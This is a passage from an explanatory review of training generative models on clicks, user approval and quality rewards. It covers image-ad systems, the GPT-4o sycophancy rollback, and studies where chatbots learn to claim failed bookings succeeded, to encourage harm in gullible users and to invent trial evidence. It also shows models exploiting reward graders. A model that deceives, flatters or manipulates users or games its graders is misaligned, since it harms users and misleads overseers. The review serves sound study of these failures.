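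The baseline in this test was stronger than the sellers' photographs that CG4CTR was compared with at Shopee, and CG4CTR no longer showed a gain. CAIG's gain was about half of what its developers had measured. The percentages are also imprecise, because the researchers appear to have calculated them from click rates rounded to two decimal places, which could shift each one by about 0.7 points. By the earlier formula for click noise, a 0.03-point gap in click rate would need about 1.3 million views of each system's images to reach two standard errors. The 0.08-point gap between the best system and the pretrained model would need about 180,000.

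A full poster's background, text and layout all affect clicks, so comparing clicks on two posters that differ in all three doesn't show which difference mattered. For *AutoPP*, another JD.com system, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2025) changed one element at a time and showed the posters to randomly chosen shoppers for ten days. This produced 50,000 pairs of posters, with at least 50 viewers per poster.

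They also changed DPO to make use of this information. The model writes out the background description, the text and the layout as one sequence of tokens, and ordinary DPO gives every token the same weight. Fan and colleagues replace the log-probability of the sequence with a weighted average:

log πʷ(y|x) = ( w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … ) / ( w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and wᵢ depends on the element the token belongs to. Suppose a design has 100 tokens for the background, 20 for the text and 30 for the layout. With equal weights, the background accounts for 67% of the total. If the background tokens have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, it accounts for 86%, so the background gets more of the credit for a win.

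This solves the problem of attributing clicks, but the data is still noisy because posters with 50 viewers get too few clicks, as did the images that trained CAIG's reward model. Displaying the posters at random rules out the uneven audiences that Meta's ad pairs may have had.

*Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists only three earlier works that train image generators directly on clicks: CG4CTR, CAIG and the system that Lu and colleagues built. Xu and colleagues, who also worked with JD.com, train on each person's clicks rather than those of groups. Their model generates the ad's text and image together. Given a user's earlier clicks, it learns to imitate an ad that the user chose.

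A test on 500 users compared the generated ads with the ones those users had clicked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity of the text rose from 0.225 without click histories to 0.435 with them. The similarity of the image backgrounds rose only from 0.617 to 0.634, and adding random past clicks lowered it to 0.606. Past clicks seem to predict the wording a person will choose much better than the background.

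### What different quality rewards do to pictures

None of these click-trained systems includes a score for how good the picture looks, a central part of Google's method. Such scores have their own weaknesses. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, for about 3,000 steps on each of several standard rewards and examined the results.

Training on HPS, a reward model built from people's preferences between images, produced bright, eye-catching pictures, but the colours became too strong, and the objects and their positions matched the prompt less well. The scores in this run began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Two other rewards check whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. GDino does this with an object detector, and ORM with a model that judges whether a picture fits its prompt. Training on either one produced simpler scenes focused on the requested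 objects, with less variety and realism. The GDino and ORM scores improved steadily in their own runs, while measures of visual appeal fell.

Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier and more moderate gains. The pictures were still too colourful, because most of the improvement in the combined reward came from HPS. Hong and colleagues found that all four kinds of training, including the combined one, also produced malformed objects, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

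To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one containing such faults, and counted how often each scorer preferred the clean one. A tie counts as half:

| Scorer | Clean image preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA, image quality | 39% | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 42% | 0 |
| HPS | 53% | 0 |
| ORM | 56% | 149 |
| GDino | 58% | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 65% | 92 |
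| ImageReward | 68% | 7 |
| ArtifactReward, their own detector | 80% | 2 |

HPS did little better than chance, and GDino usually gave both images the same score. Adding the two scores can't reveal a fault that neither model detects, which explains why the combination helped only partly. Ensembles of reward models have the same limit when their members make the same mistake.

Their detector, ArtifactReward, took little work to build. It is an existing 7-billion-parameter model that answers a yes-or-no question about whether an image contains unrealistic faults. The score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers:

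score = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining this model. A program collected the images that the model had misjudged, used a language model to find what was wrong with the question, and kept the best of the rewritten versions. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If any of the images used for the rewording were also among the 202 test pairs, the 80% would be too high.

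They then added the detector's score to each reward and trained again. In the results below, GPT-4o graded the pictures from Janus-Pro's 1-billion-parameter version, with higher numbers better:

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with detector | Visual appeal | Visual appeal with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | | 0.379 | |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
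| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

Realism rose in every case. Visual appeal fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the detector discouraged the strong colours that had raised it. Consistency with the prompt rose by 0.004 to 0.025.

The table also shows that every reward made the small model more realistic, despite the faults. The 7-billion-parameter version was much more realistic to begin with, scoring 0.547. Training it on HPS alone lowered that score to 0.475, while training it on HPS and the detector together raised it to 0.661.

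AI judges gave all of these grades, and *ImagenWorld* found that one such judge was too lenient about visual flaws, so the detector's true benefit could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. The detector also rated the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained on it for long enough might learn to make the kinds of faults it misses.

### MARBLE: when an image informs only some rewards

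Hong and colleagues added a missing reward. *MARBLE* (2026) deals with how to use several rewards when each image provides information on only some of them. A picture of a mountain shows nothing about whether the model can spell. A shop sign does, but a plain average can bury that information. Suppose a generator draws a sign several times, and two of the drawings have these normalised scores:

| Drawing | Spelling | Each of four other rewards | Average of all five |
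|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 2.0 | −0.3 | 0.16 |
| Misspelled but pretty | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.38 |

Training on the average favours the misspelled sign, even though the spelling score clearly separates the two drawings. The researchers call this dilution.

Like GDPO, MARBLE computes a separate advantage for each reward. It then computes a gradient from each advantage, scales the gradients to the same length, and finds their shortest weighted average, as MGDA does. It multiplies the result by the average length of the original gradients and applies the KL penalty separately.

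Without the scaling, MGDA leans toward the shortest gradient. In the earlier example, the gradients were (4, 1) for clicks and (−1, 1) for accuracy, and plain MGDA raised both signals by about 1. MARBLE's step would be about (0.36, 1.31), which raises clicks by about 2.8 and accuracy by about 0.95. Training failed when the researchers left out the scaling.

Computing five gradients at every step is slow, so MARBLE does it only once every ten steps. At each of the other nine steps, it combines the advantages using the stored weights and computes one gradient. The researchers prove that this gives the same update as weighting five separate, unscaled gradients, as long as no advantage exceeds a certain limit. None reached that limit in their training. Training this way runs at 97% of the speed of training with a plain weighted sum, compared with 56% when MARBLE computes all five gradients at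 every step.

When weights are reused, a batch in which no image spells its text correctly may leave the spelling reward with a weight near zero for the next nine steps. To limit this, MARBLE takes 70% of each new weight from the old one, so a weight of 0.2 falls only to 0.14 after one bad batch.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position, and OCR checks the spelling of text in the picture. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore measure general appeal or the match with the prompt. The last column is a score that the researchers did not train on:

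| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.285 | 0.279 | 5.36 |
| Plain weighted sum | 0.92 | 0.91 | 21.53 | 0.267 | 0.300 | 6.15 |
| Equal weights on separate advantages | 0.86 | 0.89 | 22.64 | 0.272 | 0.346 | 6.55 |
| Rewards in hand-designed stages | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.293 | 0.331 | 6.01 |
| MARBLE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 22.83 | 0.286 | 0.355 | 6.59 |

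MARBLE beats the plain sum on every measure, but the results only partly support the dilution explanation. The plain sum did nearly as well as MARBLE on objects and spelling, the specialised skills that dilution should have weakened. It did much worse on general appeal, where PickScore and CLIPScore ended below their starting points. The specialised rewards are pass-or-fail, so they may have had more influence on the sum than the general rewards, whose values vary less.

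Giving equal weights to separately normalised advantages, which is close to GDPO's approach, recovers most of the drop in HPSv2 and Aesthetic Score. This suggests that the normalisation matters a great deal. Changing the weights during training then improves objects and spelling. GenEval's weight often rose to about 0.3, while the weight for HPSv2, which was easy to improve, stayed below the equal share of 0.2.

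MARBLE argues that the trouble comes from adding rewards together, not from a poor choice of weights. But on nine steps out of ten, MARBLE itself trains on a weighted sum of normalised advantages, with weights that it updates during training. With only two signals, such as clicks and visual quality, each weight stays at 0.5, because the shortest weighted average of two gradients of equal length lies halfway between them.

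The researchers also compared the plain sum's update with each reward's own gradient, but in only five batches. The update opposed at least one gradient in four of them (80%). MARBLE's update never did, as the method's mathematics guarantees.

Training in hand-designed stages came close to MARBLE overall and beat it on PickScore and CLIPScore. But engineers had to choose the order of the rewards, the length of each stage and its data, and they often had to return to earlier rewards that the model had begun to forget.

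None of the five rewards checks for malformed objects, the fault that Hong and colleagues found everywhere. MARBLE reports a related problem. When the weights were recalculated at every step, visible faults could appear late in training while the average rewards were still rising.

Twenty people rated 30 pictures from each of three methods on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had made each picture. MARBLE averaged 4.41 for image quality, the staged training 3.58 and the plain sum 2.79. The researchers do not claim statistical significance, and 30 pictures per method is a small sample, although the gaps are large.

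They also checked how well the automatic scores agreed with these ratings. The correlation with image quality ratings was 0.66 for HPSv2, 0.17 for PickScore and 0.00 for CLIPScore. The high figure for HPSv2 may partly reflect the choice of pictures, because MARBLE had both the best ratings and the highest HPSv2 scores. CLIPScore, one of the five training rewards, had a correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of how well a picture matched its prompt.

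## Training on audience approval

Approval, such as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer, a vote for a candidate or a like on a post, comes from someone who has already read the output. It is sometimes a better guide to quality than a click, which shows that something caught a person's attention. But people also approve of answers that flatter them and claims they can't check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

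In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI fine-tunes its chat models on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's rules for model behaviour, and are liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened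 the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what the primary reward measured.

Small changes can add up in this way. Suppose a model can respond to a business plan honestly or with flattery, and the reference model does each half the time. With β = 0.2, a primary reward that scores the honest answer 0.4 higher reduces flattery to 12% of answers. A change that adds 0.2 to the reward for flattery raises its share to 27%, and testers might mistake the increase for a warmer tone. Three such changes together raise it to 73%.

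OpenAI also tested the combined model before release. The model generally did well on offline tests, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts, but none of the offline tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk with each model before launch, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, although nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

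*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from employees. Users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that it flattered users and tried too hard to prolong conversations. Staff who later looked for the cause concluded that training had put too much weight on the conversations that users liked.

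The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it recorded ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are the same kinds of signal as the new reward. If users like flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well on these measures.

OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the Sunday after launch and began a rollback on Monday 28 April that took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may help, but it depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because counting return visits would have favoured the faulty version.

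OpenAI also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early.

The rollback restored the version from March, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These reports can't show how much of the harm came from training on approval.

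OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring how sycophantic the model's answers were in realistic conversations and using that score as a reward signal. On an offline test where lower is better, the main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If it did, the scores may have improved partly because the model learned what that grader misses.

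Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What a thumbs-up records

Another chatbot team decided against using ratings as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these models ranked successive versions of the chatbot much as the team's main reward model did. But the team found several biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

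- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different share of positive ratings from others, so the predictor can score well by recognising the type of conversation.
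- The predictor pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Errors tied to the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood should mostly cancel in training because they are the same for every answer to a prompt, but biases toward length and flattery change the model. The team now uses the predictors only to help rank several drafts, alongside other scores.

### Finding the users who can be misled

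About six months before the GPT-4o update, a simulation had shown a more extreme version of the same problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3 8B, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated ones, then repeated this with the updated model. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples. Unlike DPO, it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits thumbs-up data.

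Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or commit violence and rated it well for supporting them, so it learned to encourage them.

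Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for that, so the researchers next made only a few of the simulated users gullible. Even when only 2% were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Such a small share is enough because the formula for the best model applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt included a description of the user. If flattery gets more approval from gullible users, the best model flatters them, whether they are 2% or 50% of all users. A smaller share only means fewer examples to learn from. The damage is also easy to miss in an average. If 2% of users are gullible, a chatbot that harms all of them and nobody else still behaves well in 98% of its conversations.

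The descriptions made gullible users easy to spot, but the result held when the wording no longer called them gullible. The simulated feedback is a larger weakness. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings, in which users felt good after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic, and they did not test with real users. They did get similar results from other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

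They tried two remedies. Mixing public safety data into every round hardly reduced harmful behaviour, even when this data made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved badly often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed.

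Standard public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. Scores often stayed the same after training on gameable feedback, and when 2% of users were gullible, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding the safety data improved the scores without removing the behaviour, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

Later studies suggest that approval is only one source of such faults. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) also trained a chatbot on simulated users and found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 became much less honest when nearly 40% of the users gave biased feedback. This doesn't conflict with the 2% result, which concerned harm aimed at particular users rather than general honesty.

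*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in open models after each stage of training. On tests of social flattery, such as needlessly validating the user, supervised fine-tuning usually caused the largest increase, and preference training added little or nothing. Results were less clear on tests of whether models gave in to a user's wrong objections. After supervised fine-tuning, all three model families were less sycophantic than their base models, although SmolLM3's rate rose from 24.5% just before this stage to 53.4% after it. Preference data for open models generally comes from annotators or AI judges, so these findings don't rule out thumbs-up data as a cause of sycophancy. They do suggest that removing user ratings from the reward wouldn't be enough to prevent it if the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning already flatter users.

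### Moloch's Bargain

Advertisers and political campaigns want audiences to approve of their messages, but those audiences usually can't check the facts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou tested what happens when models train on this kind of approval. The title refers to competitors who each gain by doing something that leaves everyone worse off.

The experiments used two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played the 20 audience members, many of them apparently film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and wrote each one's thoughts before choosing between two messages. The writing models had instructions to stay faithful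 to the source.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning is the method described in the first section, imitation of the majority's choice. Text feedback adds a second task, in which the model also learns to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. The table shows how often the trained model's message won against the untrained model's, where 50% means no improvement:

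| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

They then had GPT-4o check each message for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages that it flagged, with the relative change in brackets:

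| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Invented figures in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
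| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Invented figures on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 cases. Many of the large percentage increases start from a low base. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57.1%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15, with almost no gain in sales. Populist language rose much less in percentage terms but added more flagged messages, because the untrained models already used it in about a quarter of their statements. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer invented figures, so gains in approval didn't always come with more harm.

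The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning gave Llama a 6.3-point gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, which produced a 5.9-point gain. Both gains are points above an even split in head-to-head choices, not growth in sales. The election figures also mix models, with the gain in votes coming from Llama and the rises in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The headline social media figures, a 7.5-point gain and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

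The 14.0% rise is also weak evidence. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged 26 from the untrained model and 26 from the trained one. The whole difference comes from the other run, in which it flagged 18 and 28. Qwen's social media result is much firmer. In every run, the checker flagged 16 to 18 posts before training and 48 to 50 after training on text feedback.

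The checks are narrow. Disinformation here means a number that the source doesn't contain, so a false claim without a number doesn't count. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78, and this counts the same as a wholly invented statistic. The sales check was whether the pitch encouraged, justified or played down unfair or deceptive business practices, which isn't quite the same as whether the pitch was true. One pitch that El and Zou count as clear misrepresentation described a watch case as silicone, a material the product page didn't mention.

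People who checked 20 of the sales examples agreed with GPT-4o on 18, including all ten without a fault. Ten examples can't rule out an error rate of a few per cent, which is as large as the rate of misrepresentation being measured.

### How far simulated audiences can be trusted

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again won more often than before training, by an average of 3.7 to 7.4 points depending on the task and method. Harm rose in 13 of the 20 cases. Misrepresentation and populist language increased every time, but the other three harms rose in five cases and fell in seven. The kind of harm that training produces therefore depends partly on which audience the model is trained to please.

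In a test of the sales gains on real people, 38 paid participants compared pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after training on text feedback, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% from the simulation.

The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes that all 925 choices were independent, but 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and their choices probably tended to agree. If all 19 had always agreed, the test would have amounted to 49 choices, and a result of 56% could easily be luck. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these extremes. The participants also spent no money and never received the products.

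The human test supports the claim that simulated approval can carry over to people, at least for sales pitches. It doesn't show that the extra misrepresentation caused the gain, or that people would accept it if they noticed. El and Zou point out that real users know things the simulated ones don't and may punish a false claim. GPT-4o-mini may also have favoured messages written in a style like its own.

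The experiment may understate the effects of optimizing for approval, because one pass of imitation is a mild form of training. Companies that want to win votes or sales could train for much longer. Safeguards are also uneven. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data for GPT-4o-mini but accepted their sales and social media data.

### Persuasion with stronger training

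Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train models in a setting where fabrications are easier to count. The models played the prosecutor in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played the juror. After each of three arguments, the juror model output the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

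After 100 steps of GRPO training, the models raised the final probability given by a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, by 0.86 on average. Before training, the average rise was 0.49 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.37 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The trained models also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one, and used more pressure, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". They also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

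Some honest methods, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger gains in the juror's belief. The reward doesn't distinguish them from fabrication, so training strengthens whichever methods are easiest for the model. The models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications when asked whether a claim was true. Training them to spot false claims made them almost perfect at it, but they used misleading and coercive methods about as often as before, so poor recognition wasn't the main cause.

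Other remedies had mixed results. Describing the forbidden methods in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. The model sometimes listed a method as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its argument. A penalty of 0.3 for each forbidden method had a more lasting effect, reducing the number used by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger. However, persuasion improved less with the penalty, as the gain in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training, compared with 76% and 132% without the penalty.

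The best results came from combining the penalty with the written guidance and a first round of training on honest arguments from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. This reduced forbidden methods by 72.1% and 60.5% and increased the gain in belief by 31.0% and 48.5%. False or distorted claims were harder to remove than coercion. The same model served as juror, penalty judge and final auditor, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding what that model detects.

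### Headlines that attract without clickbait

Researchers had already met this problem in headline generation. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out to generate sensational headlines. They trained a scorer to distinguish heavily commented online headlines from plain machine-written ones, and used its score as a reward. Maximising this reward produced unnatural phrases. They got better results by adjusting the balance between the reward and imitation during training, and people judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational.

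Modern models have a similar weakness. *From What Works to Why It Works* fine-tuned a model on the results of headline tests, and the share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%. To fix this, the researchers had language models propose and check hypotheses about why some headlines do better, such as the use of a central character, and then used these hypotheses to guide fine-tuning. According to a summary by ARF, an advertising research organisation, the study used more than 23,000 tested headlines. The guided model attracted more engagement, avoided clickbait and worked better when data was scarce.

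Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, leave the language model's weights alone and steer it while it writes. They argue that clickbait is an excess of ordinary techniques. A headline may hold back a detail to interest the reader, for example, or hold back so much that it misleads. Their system therefore adds an engagement score and subtracts a clickbait penalty at every word:

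log p(y) = log p₀(y) + a · E − b · C + constant

- y is a candidate for the next token, and p₀(y) is the probability that the unguided model gives it.
- E is the engagement score of the headline so far with y added. It sums the scores for up to ten techniques, such as curiosity or emotional framing, which the editor can encourage, ignore or discourage.
- C is the estimated probability that the headline so far, with y added, is clickbait.
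- a and b are weights that the editor can change without any new training.

As with a weighted sum in fine-tuning, each score multiplies the odds of a word by its own factor. Suppose "frenzy" scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.9 for clickbait, while "rise" scores 0.5 and 0.2. With an engagement weight of a = 0.5 and no clickbait penalty, the guidance multiplies the odds of "frenzy" over "rise" by 1.22. With a clickbait penalty of b = 1, it multiplies them by 0.61.

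To train the two scorers, the researchers used Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini write a clickbait version of each, using up to three techniques. They trained the scorers on every partial headline as well as the finished ones, because the scorers have to score headlines that are still being written.

The clickbait scorer's AUROC was above 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, meaning it scored a random clickbait headline higher than a random neutral one more than 99% of the time. The test was easy because Reuters had written all the neutral headlines and GPT-4o-mini had written all the clickbait. A scorer could do well by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style, which would be little use for judging headlines that are all written by a language model.

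The results for the whole system are five example headlines, each rewritten twice with a = 0.5, once without the penalty and once with b = 1. The penalty improved one, about Arctic drilling, by shortening a laboured metaphor. In others, the penalised version looks no better. A headline about Lockheed Martin winning a $450 million Pentagon contract lost the amount and gained the question "But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which the original doesn't raise. Another, about a government dispute over encryption, gained the phrase "Behind Closed Doors".

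Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty keeps headlines engaging while making them more faithful to the story, but they tested neither claim with readers or click data and suggest doing so in future work. Neither scorer takes the article as input, so a calm but false headline would receive little penalty. Catching it would require a separate check against the article.

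## Measuring what performance costs in quality

To find out how much quality a model loses when trained on clicks, sales or approval, a developer needs to score several versions of it on both performance and quality. For example, in February 2026, Wang and colleagues published scores for five versions of RELATE, Baidu's ad-writing system, each trained on different rewards, along with results from live use.

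### RELATE's three rewards

RELATE writes search ads from the user's query, the keyword the advertiser bid on and material such as the advertiser's web page. It starts from Qwen3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and trains with GRPO on 400,000 real search ads, writing five drafts per prompt. The total reward combines three signals:

- The conversion reward is the predicted CTCVR, the rate of conversions per time shown. A small model turns the query, the ad's details and the text into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts the rate from them.
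- The quality reward has two parts. Structural quality covers length and format. Semantic quality covers relevance, factual correctness and the risk of breaking advertising rules.
- The diversity reward is a penalty for overused phrases. The system counts every sequence of two to ten tokens in the generated ads, marks the most frequent ones, and subtracts a fixed amount each time an ad uses one. Without it, the model tends to settle on a few successful templates, and people tire of seeing the same wording.

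Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an ad the same advantage, so one risky word lowers the credit of the whole ad. RELATE does this only for scores that depend on the full text, such as predicted conversions and relevance. When a single word triggers a penalty, that word alone bears it:

advantage of token t in ad i = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation + α · pₜ

Here rᵢ is the whole ad's score, and α sets the strength of the word-level penalties. The penalty pₜ is negative if the token is on a list of risky words or belongs to an overused phrase, and zero otherwise. Suppose five drafts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the best one contains the word "miracle", whose penalty is −2 after multiplying by α. Training makes every other token in that ad more likely, because each has an advantage of 1.58, but makes "miracle" less likely, because its advantage is −0.42.

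The word-level penalty also works when all five drafts contain the same risky word. A penalty on each ad's total would then be equal for all five, and GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group mean. However, a word list can't detect a false claim made of harmless words, so only the correctness score could stop the kettle ad's first false promise, "Tea in half the time".

### What the conversion reward cost

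Wang and colleagues trained five versions, each of which adds one element to the version before it. These are the scores after 150 training steps:

| Version | What it adds | Predicted conversions per view | Semantic quality | Structural quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Structural quality reward | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.937 | 0.478 |
| 2 | Conversion reward | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.834 | 0.211 |
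| 3 | Diversity reward | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.824 | 0.894 |
| 4 | Semantic quality reward | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.812 | 0.923 |
| RELATE | Word-level penalties | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.815 | 0.965 |

The conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, from 0.128% to 0.450%, but cut semantic quality by a quarter, from 0.881 to 0.658. Diversity fell by more than half. Rewarding semantic quality in version 4 repaired the damage but lowered predicted conversions by 43%. The full system has the highest semantic quality of the five versions but less than half of version 2's predicted conversions.

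RELATE beats versions 1 and 4 on both predicted conversions and semantic quality, and version 2 beats version 3 on both. On these two signals alone, version 2 and RELATE form the Pareto front, and choosing between them means deciding how much semantic quality to give up for more predicted conversions. Across all four columns, only version 4 is dominated. Version 1 joins the front because it has the best structural quality, and version 3 joins because neither version 2 nor RELATE beats it on every column.

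Hypervolume turns such a front into one number. Each model matches or beats every combination of scores in the rectangle between the reference point and its own scores. The hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once. From the point (0, 0), with conversions in per cent:

hypervolume = 0.450 × 0.658 + 0.203 × (0.939 − 0.658) ≈ 0.296 + 0.057 = 0.353

The first product is the area of version 2's whole rectangle, and the second is the area of the part of RELATE's rectangle that lies above it. With three signals, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

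Hypervolume is useful for comparing sets of models. Without RELATE, version 4 would take its place on the front and the hypervolume would be 0.347, so the word-level penalties increased it by less than 2%. Without version 2, the hypervolume would be 0.263. Removing version 2 therefore lowers the hypervolume much more than removing RELATE, although Baidu deployed RELATE.

This happens because any quality above zero counts when the reference point is (0, 0). If Baidu refused to publish ads from any model with a semantic quality below 0.8, it could measure from (0, 0.8) instead. Version 2 would then contribute nothing, and the whole hypervolume of 0.028 would come from RELATE. Changing the unit of conversions matters much less, because it multiplies every hypervolume by the same factor, so the sets rank the same.

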